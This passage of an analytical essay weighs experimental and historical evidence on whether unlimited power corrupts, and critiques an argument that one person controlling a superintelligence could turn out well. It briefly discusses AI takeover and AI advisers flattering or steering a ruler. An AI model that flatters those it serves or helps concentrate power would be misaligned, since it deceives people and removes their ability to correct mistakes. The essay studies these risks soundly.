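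Even an accurate account of the causes can fail if the new situation changes them. Trott quotes Steel's example of a Malaysian village where wealthy farmers gave feasts for everyone, paid labourers a bonus after the harvest and made allowances for tenants when crops were poor, partly to make sure they would have workers in future. Then a government irrigation project allowed two rice crops a year. The farmers now had to clear the fields quickly between crops, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, and the customs no longer served that purpose. Even a perfect measurement of the farmers' generosity before the project could have led to a wrong prediction of how they would treat their neighbours once they stopped needing their labour.

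### What toxicologists do

Toxicologists have to extrapolate because they test large doses of a chemical on animals, then advise on the much smaller doses that people encounter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of rats develop tumours at 100 milligrams a day (adjusted for body size) and that people take in 0.1 milligrams a day. If risk is proportional to dose, one person in 10,000 will develop a tumour, or 30,000 people in a population of 300 million, but if the chemical is harmless below 1 milligram, nobody will.

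Toxicologists traditionally draw a line without a threshold for chemicals that cause cancer and assume a threshold for other poisons, according to EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*. A 1996 proposal set out a new approach for carcinogens that show evidence of a threshold.

Toxicologists can use the straight line without believing that it is true. According to *Uncertainty of Estimates of Cancer Risks Derived by Extrapolation*, the method is meant to allow for uncertainty about which formula is right, and to overstate the danger rather than understate it.

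For many other chemicals, regulators take a dose that seemed harmless in animals and divide it by an *uncertainty factor*, often 100, to get an acceptable dose for people. Steel (2011), in *Extrapolation, uncertainty factors, and the precautionary principle*, argues that the adoption of these factors in the United States in the 1950s makes sense as precaution but not as cost-benefit analysis, because the necessary figures were lacking. Someone worried about unlimited authority could likewise treat the straight curve as a safe assumption without claiming to know that it is correct.

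However, this comparison understates the difficulty of predicting the effects of unlimited power. Toxicologists work downwards towards a dose of zero, which they have normally observed in a control group of untreated animals. Leaving aside the jump from rats to people, a low dose lies between two observed doses, so estimating its effects is interpolation by King and Zeng's definition. Low doses are hard to study because their effects are too rare to detect in a few hundred animals. Predicting the effects of unlimited power means extrapolating upwards, to a level that no one has observed.

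An uncertainty factor also cannot justify a dose higher than those tested. Toxicologists divide a dose that seemed harmless by a factor such as 100 to set a permitted dose. With the same method, a factor of 100 would allow an agent that had behaved well with authority over a thousand people to have authority over only ten.

Toxicology has its own weaknesses as a guide to caution. Grandjean (2005), in *Non-precautionary aspects of toxicology*, criticises its focus on simplified systems and single hazards, which leaves less attention for differences in individual susceptibility. Experiments on power are also simpler than the case of unlimited authority, in which an agent would have more of nearly everything at once.

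### What missing data allow

The probability that a leader of eight billion people would choose selfishly could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the experiments cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the shape of the curve.

An argument for the third premise can't assume that the response never falls as the dose rises, because the premise is about whether it ever does. Under that assumption, the probability for a world ruler would be at least 61 per cent by Bendahan and colleagues' figures, or at least 26 per cent by Giurge and colleagues' counts.

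A weaker assumption would limit how fast the response can change, as King and Zeng do in their proof. Going from three followers to eight billion takes about 9.4 tenfold increases. If the probability of a selfish choice could change by at most 5 percentage points per tenfold increase, it would be between 14 and 100 per cent at eight billion followers. With a limit of 6.5 points, the range would again be 0 to 100. Between one follower and three, the probability rose at a rate of 46 points per tenfold increase. Learning anything from this method therefore requires assuming that the rest of the curve is far flatter than the only stretch the experiment covered.

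When the evidence is consistent with any answer, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. One argument places that burden on anyone who would grant irreversible authority. If a minister turns out badly, her colleagues can dismiss her and choose more carefully next time, but by the time people learn that someone with permanent, unchecked power has turned out badly, they can no longer do anything about it.

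Acton held that we should presume against the powerful, and more strongly as their power grows. This presumption is easier to defend as a rule about the burden of proof than as a forecast. The rule can be justified even if the curve stops rising, as long as mistakes about more powerful people do more harm and are harder to correct, which is plausible even if power never changes anyone's character.

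The reply is that every alternative lacks data too. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI system that is not modelled on a human, a world of many competing emulations, or a lasting agreement to build neither. A toxicologist can recommend a dose of zero because people can usually live without a new additive. But refusing authority to a copy of a kind person does not remove the danger if a crueller person, or a machine with stranger aims, takes that authority instead. Davidson compares two such unobserved outcomes, human takeover and AI takeover. Requiring proof that an option is safe would rule out every option, including inaction.

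This reply works against anyone who demands proof only from those who would trust a copy. But the options still differ, because only some of them let people correct a mistake. Overseers who can withdraw authority can also increase it in small steps, each only a little beyond the last level they observed, as four followers are only a little beyond three. They would still be extrapolating each time, but over distances too short for the choice of curve to make much difference. An irrevocable grant requires extrapolating over the whole distance at once.

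Increasing an agent's power gradually also has limits. It takes time, which the overseers may not have if a rival is about to seize permanent control. The overseers cannot run a trial of the last step, because removing the final check removes their ability to end the trial. Before that step, they can observe only how the agent behaves while somebody can still stop it.

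## Whether the effect levels off

Overseers who raised an agent's power in small steps might see its conduct worsen for a while and then level off. The argument's third premise allows for this, but how reassuring it is depends on the cause. The measure may have reached its maximum while the behaviour continues to change. The psychological effect may have reached its limit because the person has no inhibitions left to lose. Or the motive may be satisfied because the person has everything he wants.

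### When the measure runs out

A probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a rising curve for the chance of a selfish choice has to flatten eventually, whatever leaders are like. Games also limit how selfish a choice can be. If the most a leader can take is $8, one who would have taken $80 looks the same as one who only wanted $8.

In the Big Robber game, the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer and his team let 320 students each take up to half the earnings of 16 others, or about €100. More than half of the students took the maximum and almost all took something, although the same students shared money in games with a single partner, according to the University of Zurich's *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses*. Some said they would have liked to take more than half, according to the researchers' *Selfish to the Masses* in Springer Nature Communities.

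Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, repeated the game with 119 student robbers. This time 68 per cent of the robbers took the maximum, which was half the victims' money, and the average robber took 42 per cent. In another version, 222 students could take any share, and they took 69 per cent on average. The researchers did not present this comparison as a test, but it suggests that the ceiling at 50 per cent came largely from the rules of the game. Some students had their own limit, since the average fell from 84 to 69 per cent of the permitted maximum when that maximum doubled.

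### How a leader reaches a plateau

Written out in full, Bendahan and colleagues' theory of gain and discomfort predicts a plateau. Let *x* be the amount she takes and *s* the most that the norm accepts. The leader starts with *L*, gains *g* from each unit she takes, and feels discomfort *d*(*p*), which falls as her power *p* rises, for each unit beyond *s*. Her utility, or overall satisfaction, is

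*U*(*x*) = *L* + *gx* − *d*(*p*) × max(*x* − *s*, 0).

The last term is zero until she passes the norm. Up to that point each unit adds *g*, so she always takes at least *s*. Beyond it, each unit adds *g* − *d*(*p*). If discomfort is greater than the gain, she stops at the norm. If discomfort is smaller, every further unit makes her better off, so she takes the largest amount available. She therefore switches from stopping at the norm to taking the largest amount at the level of power where *d*(*p*) = *g*, and power beyond that level has no further effect on her willingness.

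Suppose each unit gives her 5 points and takes 6 from her followers, which is the ratio in the experiments. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the norm accepts 10 units and she can take up to 30. If each unit beyond the norm causes her discomfort worth 8 points, taking it would leave her 3 points worse off, so she takes 10 units and her followers lose 60 points. If more power lowers her discomfort to 4, she takes all 30 and they lose 180. Lowering it again to 1 changes nothing. But if the extra power also lets her take 3,000 units, her followers lose 18,000 points, although she is no more willing to take from them than before.

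The formula predicts that nobody stops between the norm and the maximum. Yet about a third of the students in Bachler and colleagues' repetition took 10 or 33 per cent when they could have taken 50. They may have thought a modest theft was acceptable, and so stopped at their own norm. Or each further unit taken may cause more discomfort than the last, so that a leader stops when the next one would bother her more than it would benefit her. Such a leader might not take more even if the maximum were higher. In that version of the theory, the harm could level off along with the willingness if power eventually stopped lowering her discomfort.

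The average over many leaders can be smooth even if each one switches suddenly to acting selfishly. In a group of 100 leaders, for example, 39 might switch with one follower or fewer, another 22 by the time they have three, and 4 more at some higher number. The other 35 would never switch, because their discomfort never falls below the gain. The share of selfish leaders would then rise from 39 to 61 per cent and level off at 65 per cent, as on the ceiling curve.

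The same plateau could also appear if all 100 leaders were identical and each behaved selfishly about two times in three. Selecting leaders carefully would then make no difference, whereas in the first case it could find the 35 who are safe however much power they have.

Bendahan and colleagues' longer experiment suggests that leaders differ. High-power leaders had a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly in all five final rounds. If they had been identical and had decided each round independently, that would imply an 83 per cent chance per round, and practically nobody would have avoided a selfish choice throughout the last two stages. But 19 per cent of those who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll did. They may be people who never switch, or people who would switch if given more power than three followers and a few dollars.

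### The same propensity with more victims

A leader's *propensity* to abuse power is the probability that he will do so. The *consequence* is what other people lose if he does. A ceiling on propensity puts no limit on the consequence. If *P* is the probability of abuse, *N* the number of people affected and *h* the loss to each, then

expected loss = *P* × *N* × *h*.

Suppose the probability of abuse stays at 0.65 and each victim would lose $1,000. For three people, the expected loss is 0.65 × 3 × $1,000 = $1,950. For eight billion, it is $5.2 trillion. The probability would have to fall to about one in four billion to bring that loss back down to $1,950. If the curve instead kept rising until the probability reached 1, the expected loss would be $8 trillion, only about 50 per cent more. The number of people the leader can affect therefore matters much more for total harm than whether propensity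 levels off at 65 per cent or reaches 100.

However, those eight billion people would have leaders anyway. If they lived in groups of three, each under an independent leader with the same propensity, the expected loss would also be $5.2 trillion, but about 35 per cent of the groups would almost certainly lose nothing, and their members could help the others. Under a single ruler, there is a 35 per cent chance that nobody loses anything and a 65 per cent chance that everybody does.

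Concentrating power therefore does not by itself increase the expected loss, but it makes it possible for everything to go wrong at once. The expected loss grows if the ruler can take more from each person than the leader of a small group could. That seems likely if the ruler has very wide discretion, because such a ruler could imprison people or take their homes, and a leader in a money game cannot.

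### Concern that does not keep up with numbers

The effect may also level off because people stop responding to the number of others they affect. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016), in *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*, tested this with games in which a decider could provide a good that benefited herself, a poor receiver or both, at a cost to a group of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers. Each payer's cost per unit stayed the same as the group grew, whereas in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments adding people lowered the cost to each.

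Deciders were more considerate with four payers than with one, providing less of the good. Adding payers beyond four made no difference on average. In one game, each unit of the good gave the decider and the receiver 1 each and cost every payer 1. With 32 payers, deciders still provided 5.6 units on average, which created total benefits of 11.2 and total costs of 179.2.

About 65 per cent of the participants cared about other people's welfare but ignored the size of at least one group they affected. Among those who had shared most generously with the poor receiver, about a quarter took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and spread across many people. Someone who had seen them deal only with the poor receiver would have misjudged them.

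This is direct evidence that the effect levels off as the number of people affected grows, although it covers only 4 to 32 people. The plateau is not reassuring, because the payers' total losses kept growing after the deciders' restraint stopped increasing.

The researchers behind the Big Robber game offer a possible reason. People dislike inequality, but they may judge it by comparing their own share of the total with the average victim's share. Suppose a robber and *N* victims start with 10 units each, and he takes half of what each victim has. He ends up with 10 + 5*N* units and each victim with 5, out of a total of 10(*N* + 1). The gap between their shares is

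(10 + 5*N* − 5) / 10(*N* + 1) = 1/2.

The gap is 50 percentage points whether he robs one person, 16 or eight billion, but his gain rises from 5 units to 80 to 40 billion. If his only scruple were about this kind of inequality, he would feel no worse about robbing the whole world than about robbing one neighbour, and he would have far more reason to do it.

People also respond weakly to the number of lives at risk when they are trying to help. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine being a British minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to prevent deaths from flooding. They allotted an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain, £2,972 per person to save five, £721 per person to save 32, and about £7 per person to save 10,812.

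The budget was also capped at £100,000, which would have provided only about £9 each for the largest group. But it would have provided £3,125 each for the group of 32, more than four times what participants gave. Total spending rose by roughly £14,000 for every tenfold increase in the number of lives. Concern that grows this way keeps growing, but each additional life soon adds almost nothing.

Brain scans of the same participants showed weaker responses to larger numbers of British lives at risk, even though the sums they allotted had risen. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes emotion as an on/off system that is relatively insensitive to numbers. One interpretation is that deliberate thought partly compensates for this insensitivity. If so, a ruler who considered the numbers might treat a large population better than one who relied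 on compassion. However, the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

### Larger prizes and richer people

If wants can be satisfied, people should eventually care less about taking more. Researchers have looked for signs of this by raising the stakes in money games. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 18 comparisons from dictator games. People gave away a slightly smaller share (by 0.14 standard deviations) when the stakes were higher.

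The effect may be small because the experiments rarely raised the stakes by much. In the median dictator study the higher stake was only $20, and it was 4.5 times the lower one. The effect tended to be larger where the stakes differed more. A line fitted to the results predicts that giving drops by 0.44 standard deviations when one stake is a hundred times the other. No dictator study used a larger ratio, and only two comparisons, with 45 people each, reached that one. One found a very large drop in giving and the other found none. These results show no sign that people become more generous as the prize grows, but the effect could still level off at larger sums.

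In the *ultimatum game*, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Larney and colleagues found almost no effect of stakes in this game, even though one study included stakes a thousand times larger than others. A veto may therefore keep offers fair as the stakes rise, but the difference between the two games could also be due to chance.

The best evidence for satiation comes from people who are already rich. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) ran similar games with people who had at least €1 million in the bank. These millionaires gave more to recipients with low incomes than participants in any earlier study had. They were also more generous when the recipient was powerless than when he could reject the offer. Acton's dictum would lead one to expect the opposite. But the amounts researchers can afford to offer mean little to a millionaire, so the experiment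 doesn't show that rich people would give up something they valued.

Studies of less extreme differences have found much smaller effects. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, summarises a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 471 studies and 2.34 million participants. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports a correlation of .065 between social class and helpful or generous behaviour. If both followed a bell curve, someone of above-average class would have about a 52 per cent chance of being more generous than average.

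The correlation was .079 for help that required time or resources, but only .039 for the intention to help. Wu's team concludes that people of higher class are mainly more able to help, and not much more willing. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed part of the same data in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* and found a pattern that fits this conclusion. The link with class was more positive when helping cost money and more negative when the helper dealt directly with the person in need.

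Wealth is also an imperfect substitute for power. Most of these studies measured class by education, income, occupation or people's own sense of their rank, none of which exempts anyone from the law. Rich people can give money away without becoming much less comfortable, but a ruler who gives away power creates someone who can oppose him, so he might fund hospitals generously and still refuse to hold an election. Most of the studies also measured only the class people already had, so they don't show that becoming richer makes anyone kinder.

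### Wants that run out and wants that do not

A world ruler who wanted only luxury might do little harm. Spending a billion dollars a year on himself would cost each of eight billion people 12.5 cents. The ruler of a country of 50,000 would have to take $20,000 from each person to live equally well. As long as a ruler's appetite for comfort has some limit, the burden on each subject shrinks as the population grows. This is a good reason to expect greed to do less harm per person at the highest levels of power, even if the ruler is no kinder.

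The argument works much less well for status, which depends on comparison with other people. A ruler might be content once he ranked first, but he could stay first by preventing anyone else from rising. He might also want to be admired. In the meta-analysis on social class, the link between class and generosity was .065 when other people could see the behaviour and .016 when they could not. Only a few studies tested this, but the result resembles what Zhu and colleagues found for power, and it would make sense if people who already have money still want a good reputation. A ruler could get praise without earning it if he controlled the newspapers and schools.

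The desire to control what people believe may be even harder to satisfy. A ruler who wants everyone to agree with him hasn't succeeded until the last dissenters give in, and they are likely to be the most stubborn, so he might use more force on each person as he gets closer to his goal. Louis XIV already had immense wealth when he outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, and more luxury would hardly have changed his mind. He may have feared disunity as well as wanting religious agreement, so the case does not separate the two motives.

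Whether a satisfied ruler becomes generous therefore depends on what he wanted. Money games can't settle this, because they measure how people divide money, not whether they lose interest in being obeyed or believed. Choosing an unselfish person to copy would not remove the problem. Someone with few material wants might still care a great deal about how others live, and unlimited authority would give her endless opportunities to correct them. Dearnaley's micromanaging autocrat could be this kind of ruler.

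## Whether unchecked power differs in kind

The argument's fourth premise is that whatever makes people behave badly in laboratories, offices and palaces would also affect someone with unlimited authority. This can be false even if the amount of bad behaviour stays the same, because the causes may differ. For example, a dictator who imprisons rivals because he fears them has a different motive from a ruler who interferes in people's lives because she thinks she can improve them, even if both imprison the same number of people.

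A qualitative break is a change in the causes of behavior. A steep curve is different because the same cause operates throughout, with a rapidly growing effect. For example, if a leader leaves $3 alone, takes $8 and would do almost anything for $8 million, greed explains the whole curve.

Extrapolating from a trend can miss a sudden break in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler's fear equals his chance of losing power in a given year times what he would lose. A minister has a 10 per cent chance of losing something worth 10 points to her, so her fear is 1. A dictator has the same chance of losing 100 points, because his successor would probably kill him, so his fear is 10. A ruler of the whole world might have 1,000 points to lose, and extrapolating the trend gives a fear of 100. But if nobody can remove him, his chance of losing power is zero, and so is his fear. More data on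 ministers and dictators would not reveal this drop, because all of them could lose power.

Unlimited authority might free its holder from four things that other rulers have faced: rivals who could overthrow him, people whose work or loyalty he needed, honest disagreement, and correction by others. Each of these has given rulers some reasons to be cruel and some to hold back.

### When allies can no longer threaten

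Dictators have the most to fear from their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and generals removed 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed 32.

This danger also restrains dictators. No court can make a dictator keep his promises to his allies, so only their ability to overthrow him stops him from taking their share of power. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that councils and ruling parties make power-sharing possible only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

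Svolik's model explains how a dictator can escape the threat. The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic is simpler than his. If the dictator breaks his bargain, his allies can submit and get nothing, or they can rebel, gaining 100 points if they succeed and losing 60 if they fail. Rebelling is better than submitting if the probability of success, π, satisfies

100π > 60(1 − π),

which means that π has to be above 37.5 per cent. At first it is 60 per cent. The dictator puts a friend in charge of the secret police, which lowers it to 50, and then dismisses a general, which lowers it to 40. The allies let both moves pass because they are unsure what he intends and whether a rebellion would work. One more appointment lowers it to 35 per cent. Now he can take everything else, and they will submit.

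Svolik calls rulers *contested* autocrats before this point and *established* autocrats after it. He expects few dictators to become established, but thinks it can happen in any kind of dictatorship. The model is a precedent for a break, because the dictator's power grows gradually while one of the main causes of his restraint disappears at a particular point.

Mao's behaviour got worse after he became invulnerable. According to the historians Svolik cites, Mao "listened to interests within the system" before 1958 and overrode them later. The Great Leap Forward began in 1958. Historians also distinguish between Stalin before and after his purges, but that case is less clear because he became invulnerable through the purges themselves. Some of a ruler's worst violence may therefore come while he is removing the last people who could stop him.

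In a broader study with similar results, *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power in his own hands.

But established autocrats have escaped only the threat from their allies. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein and a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi, so both had good reason to stay afraid after their inner circles had become harmless. These cases show what happens when a ruler no longer fears his allies but still fears everybody else, which could easily be worse than fearing both or neither.

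If a ruler lost all fear, he would have no reason to purge possible rivals, take their families hostage, or honour promises to people he once had to placate. People he had attacked because they were dangerous should then be safer, while those he had treated well for the same reason should be less safe. The effect of losing fear alone on the rest of the population is unclear.

### A ruler who needs nobody

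Rulers have exploited people for their labour, but they have also built roads and schools because healthy, educated people produce more to tax. A ruler with enough machines would need nobody's labour, and so would no longer have these reasons to exploit people or to invest in them.

Oil states are a partial precedent. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* studies "coordination goods", such as a free press and the right to assemble, which help people run businesses but also organise a revolution. A ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue by suppressing them, while a ruler with oil or foreign aid can suppress them and lose little. Among rulers who depend on a small group of supporters, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of the economy roughly halved the risk of losing power. It made no detectable difference for rulers who needed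 broad support.

Oil dictators suppress the press because they are afraid of revolution. A ruler who had machine labour, and so needed nobody's work, and who also had no revolution to fear would have no practical reason to allow a free press or to ban one. Such a ruler might therefore not behave like a more extreme oil dictator.

Evidence on leaders who are secure but still depend on supporters is somewhat discouraging. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024) studied 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They argue that a new leader has to reward her supporters generously because they fear she will soon replace them. Over the years she removes the people she dislikes, and the rest become confident of keeping their places. They then stay loyal for smaller rewards, so she can spend less on them and on the public.

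As the theory predicts, public services and freedoms declined the longer a leader stayed in office, but the effect was small. Between the first year and the tenth, an index of everything leaders provide fell by about 0.13 standard deviations. Moving from a fairly small group of essential supporters to a fairly large one raised the same index by about one standard deviation.

The importance of that group is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in an influential earlier book by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and others biased its results by leaving out relevant variables. Melnick and colleagues compare each country with itself over time, which removes some possible biases but not all. Time in office is only a rough measure of how secure a leader is.

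Melnick and colleagues' model makes a stark prediction about complete security. A leader's utility in it is

*U* = *Ψ* × *s* + (*R* − *pg* − *Wz*) + *μa*.

Here *Ψ* is the value of staying in office, and *s* is 1 if the leader survives and 0 if she doesn't. From her revenue *R*, she spends *pg* on an amount *g* of public goods at price *p*, and *Wz* on private rewards of *z* for each of her *W* essential supporters. The last term is her pleasure in having people she likes around her. If survival is certain, *s* is always 1 and spending on anybody else only reduces what she keeps, so her best choice is to provide nothing.

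However, the formula leaves out any concern for the public, because the model is about leaders who want to survive. Suppose a perfectly secure ruler cares slightly about the benefit people get from public goods. Melnick and colleagues use √*g* for this benefit in their examples. If he gives it a weight of *b*, he chooses *g* to maximise *b*√*g* − *pg*, and the answer is

*g* = (*b* / 2*p*)².

With *b* = 0.02 and a price of 1, he provides 0.0001 units. If machines lower the price to 0.0001, he provides 10,000 units, although he cares no more than before. A ruler with very little goodwill can therefore give a great deal if giving costs almost nothing. But if *b* is zero, he provides nothing at any price. Machines would also make it cheaper for a ruler who enjoys people's suffering to cause it.

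A ruler who no longer needs other people's labour has one less reason to enslave them and one less reason to keep them healthy. What he wants for its own sake then matters much more, including anything he wrongly believes to be good for them.

### Disagreement from a machine

Powerful people hear less honest disagreement than others do, and fear is one reason. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who relies on an adviser to tell him when he is in danger. A competent adviser knows when the dictator is vulnerable, so he also knows when betrayal would succeed, which makes an incompetent adviser safer for the dictator.

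In the model, a dictator who has repressed his opponents is more afraid of losing power, because whoever replaces him is more likely to execute him. He therefore chooses advisers who are more loyal but less competent, and makes worse decisions. As examples, Egorov and Sonin note that Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that before invading Ukraine he ignored experts who did not fully support the plan. They add that Franco's competent economic reforms in Spain followed a sharp drop in repression, which also fits the model.

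A ruler with nothing to fear would be free to appoint competent people. This would remove one source of bad advice, but the advisers would still have reasons to flatter him, since he could give them anything or take everything away. If nobody else has any power, everyone has to compete for his favour.

A truthful machine adviser might solve that problem, because it would not need favours. Disasters that a ruler does not want should then become rarer. The Great Leap Forward might have ended sooner if Mao had received accurate reports of the famine. But accurate information would not make a ruler who means harm kinder. If he wanted to wipe out a religious minority, the machine could tell him where its members were hiding.

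Truthful answers from an obedient machine would not fully replace human dissent, because a general who says that an order is wrong may also refuse to carry it out. The machine can explain in detail why an order is wrong and then carry it out perfectly, so the ruler would be better informed than any king but would meet no resistance.

Egorov and Sonin observe that a dictator who relies on subordinates for information in effect shares power with them. The same should apply if the adviser is a machine. A machine whose advice the ruler depends on has influence over what he does, and its honest advice does no good if he ignores it.

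### Mistakes nobody can undo

Checks on power influence rulers in advance, because rulers know that others may punish them. Checks also limit damage afterwards, even if the ruler never expected resistance. For example, the Belgian parliament helped take the Congo away from Leopold, and a later government can repeal a bad law.

Suppose a well-meaning ruler makes one disastrous decision every ten years. If somebody reverses each decision after two years, people live under one about a fifth of the time. If nobody can reverse them and the ruler never notices the harm, five are in force after fifty years, even though his character and judgement are the same as in the first case.

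The dictatorships with strong institutions that Blattman and colleagues studied grew about as fast as democracies, so the correction need not come from voters. But an agent with unchecked power would not have even a party or council above it, and only it could correct itself. Outcomes should therefore get worse, or at least more variable, even if power does not tempt it to misbehave.

### The case that secure power purifies

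Seth Herd's defence of unchecked power depends on its differing in kind from limited power. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) considers a person with complete control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than any human. His argument has roughly four premises.

1. Cruelty by past rulers came largely from competition, fear, greed and bad information.
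2. Secure power, with a truthful superintelligent adviser, removes these causes.
3. Most people wish others more good than ill.
4. People's characters depend heavily on their circumstances, so they become better in good ones.

Herd concludes that although competition for power corrupts people, "secure power probably purifies". He expects good or very good long-term results in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. For the people most likely to gain control of such a system, he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. Such outcomes include a truly horrible person causing suffering on a vast scale.

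Herd calls his uncertainty large but "relatively well-calibrated". It is hard to see how he could know this, because forecasters check their calibration by comparing many predictions with what happened, and nobody has ever held the power he describes. He also says that he found almost no other close analysis of the question.

The essay grew out of a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. The two writers privately exchanged drafts of their statements for about a month, revising them in response to each other over about ten rounds, and published them while still disagreeing. Readers then added their own objections.

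#### Why rulers were cruel

Herd's main historical example is late Russian serfdom, which he says he knows about only from asking two AI models. Nobles exploited their serfs for money, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced ruin, but sadism was apparently rare. As an example of incompetence, he describes a regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. The official had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years, and he eventually killed himself.

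One reader replied that this only shows that cruel people had motives. Plenty of decent people also want money and sex but don't hurt others to get them. The reader thinks that being willing to do serious harm for a small gain is what makes someone bad. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to somebody whose AI could outproduce everyone else. Such a ruler would only need more empathy than sadism, which he thinks even most powerful people have.

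Both could be right about the same man. Suppose he counts a stranger's welfare as a thousandth of his own. He will give up 1 unit of welfare to give a stranger 2,000, but he will also take 500 from a stranger to gain 1. If extreme wealth leaves him only with chances to help others greatly at little loss to himself, he will look like a saint. If he still wants anything that others have to suffer for, such as obedience or religious unity, he will be as ruthless as the serf owner.

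The money games are some evidence against Herd's first premise. The leaders were secure, well informed and without rivals, so greed was the only one of his four causes that clearly remained. Yet many took the money even in the weakest position. Security and good information were not enough to make them behave well, so Herd's argument has to rely largely on material abundance.

The bargaining experiment is more favourable to Herd. Power had less effect on players facing a completely helpless partner, which looks like a small break in the direction he expects, though such a game lasts minutes rather than the centuries a reign might last.

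#### What security would leave behind

cousin_it relies on Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, and concludes that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power. Herd blames the rubber trade and says that a ruler with an ASI would have no such need. cousin_it's reply is that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either. Herd attributes their destruction to greed for land, which a ruler with galaxies to spare would not feel.

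cousin_it has a further objection that greed cannot answer. A ruler rich enough to look after his favourite creatures might not choose existing humans as his favourites. He could design new ones, or keep some people and discard the rest. Nobody would be competing with him for land or money, so this danger would come entirely from his tastes. Herd's third premise has to rule it out.

Another reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this concern would survive, but thought it much less serious than the fear that a successor would torture one's family. He added that wanting approval could even help, because the simplest way to win it is to give people what they want. He also thought admiration would lose much of its appeal if the ruler had his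 AI force everybody to admire him.

That last point assumes he would know or care that the admiration was fake. If he controlled the schools, the next generation might admire him sincerely, even though he hadn't forced any particular person to do so.

The other disputed part of the premise is the AI adviser. cousin_it says rulers have always preferred yes-men, and expects them to reject an AI that second-guesses them and to drift further from reality with one that flatters them. Herd accepts that current AI systems are highly sycophantic, but thinks a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, because it would have to be very good at distinguishing truth from imagination. He thinks the ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember asking.

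Remembering it might not trouble him much, since people knowingly hire publicists and avoid friends who criticise them. Herd himself says in a footnote that leaders tend to acquire sycophants and distance themselves from those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency would also lead them to tell the ASI to be sycophantic.

Even an honest adviser would have to decide which truths to bring up. One commenter imagines an AI that keeps pointing out contradictions in what the ruler says, which might gradually turn him into a utilitarian (someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing). Another AI could truthfully tell him that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Herd expects most people who reflect to arrive at "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", giving considerable weight to other people's freedom and wellbeing while keeping plenty of resources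 for themselves. The commenter finds this far too specific. If the choice of topics changes the ruler's final views, whoever designed the adviser has partly shaped them.

#### Whether goodwill is enough

Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others more good than ill. He thinks the vast majority of humans meet this standard, including most people with psychopathic traits. He estimated in a later comment that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, but acknowledged that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power.

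A ruler with this kind of goodwill could still do great harm. cousin_it suggests that a well-meaning ruler might impose conversion therapy on gay people or try to create a "New Soviet Man". Such a ruler would have a positive *b* in the formula above and would spend heavily on what he considered improvements. Herd's own list of risks includes a basically good person who makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it, for instance by failing to recognise that AI systems can suffer. But he considers permanent mistakes unlikely, since the ruler would have centuries to reconsider and nothing to gain from being wrong.

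#### Whether comfort improves people

The fourth premise received the most detailed reply. The commenter who raised the problem of framing thinks extreme comfort often leads to complacency, and people tend to grow morally through hardship and unpleasant emotions they did not choose. He thinks a three-year-old whose AI granted every wish, and who never faced a challenge without asking for one, probably wouldn't become the best version of himself.

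Herd's ruler is an adult, but the commenter thinks his future would be similarly unpredictable. On his reading, Herd assumes that the ruler has a small, constant chance each day of asking for whatever sets him on a good path. If that chance is ε, the probability that he has asked within *T* days is

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, the chance that he will have asked is about 97 per cent after a century, and it approaches certainty with more time.

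But he might first ask for something that ends his interest in the question, such as a change to his own mind. Let δ be the daily chance of that. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that he ever reaches the good path is

ε / (ε + δ).

If δ is three times ε, this is 25 per cent, and waiting longer doesn't improve it. Patience helps only if the ruler rarely makes irreversible choices. Herd thinks the ruler would rarely make them, because committing to one path would mean giving up freedom. Other people couldn't step in if Herd turned out to be wrong.

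Herd told the commenter that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. The ruler would only have to tell his AI to make life better for people, and someone with slightly more goodwill than ill will would probably do so. He added that he had never called the outcome guaranteed. This position is weaker than the essay's because it no longer includes the idea that power makes people better. The forecast then depends on the ruler's initial goodwill and on generosity requiring almost no sacrifice.

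#### Compared with what

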